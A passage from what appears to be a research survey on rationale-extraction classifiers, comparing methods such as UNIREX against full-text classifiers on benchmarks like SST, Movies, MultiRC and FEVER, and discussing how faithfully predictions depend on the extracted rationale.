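Brinner and Zarrieß's single network and the method proposed in *UNIREX* avoid most of the accuracy loss by letting the classifier read the whole text. *UNIREX* adds loss terms that train the classifier to keep its prediction when given only the rationale, but not when the rationale is removed. The version in which the classifier and extractor share an encoder came within 0.6 points of the ordinary classifier on SST, Movies, MultiRC and E-SNLI.

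When a classifier reads the whole text, there is no guarantee that its prediction depends only on the rationale. When the classifier was given only the rationale, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.11 on SST and 0.21 on Movies, so it had also been using words outside the rationale.

None of the comparisons in the table includes a large language model, so they do not show how far a rationale model trails the strongest current classifiers. The closest evidence is from *EffComp*, where a language model answered slightly more questions correctly from a small selection of the retrieved text than from all of it. However, search results contain a lot of irrelevant material, and discarding it is easier than shortening a text in which most sentences are relevant to the label.

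Rationale models now typically score 0 to 4 points lower than a full-text classifier with a similar encoder on sentiment and topic classification. For tasks where the answer depends on finding a particular sentence, the best comparable figures are still from 2020. They show a loss of about 5 points on FEVER and MultiRC without human highlights, and less than 1 point with some human highlights.
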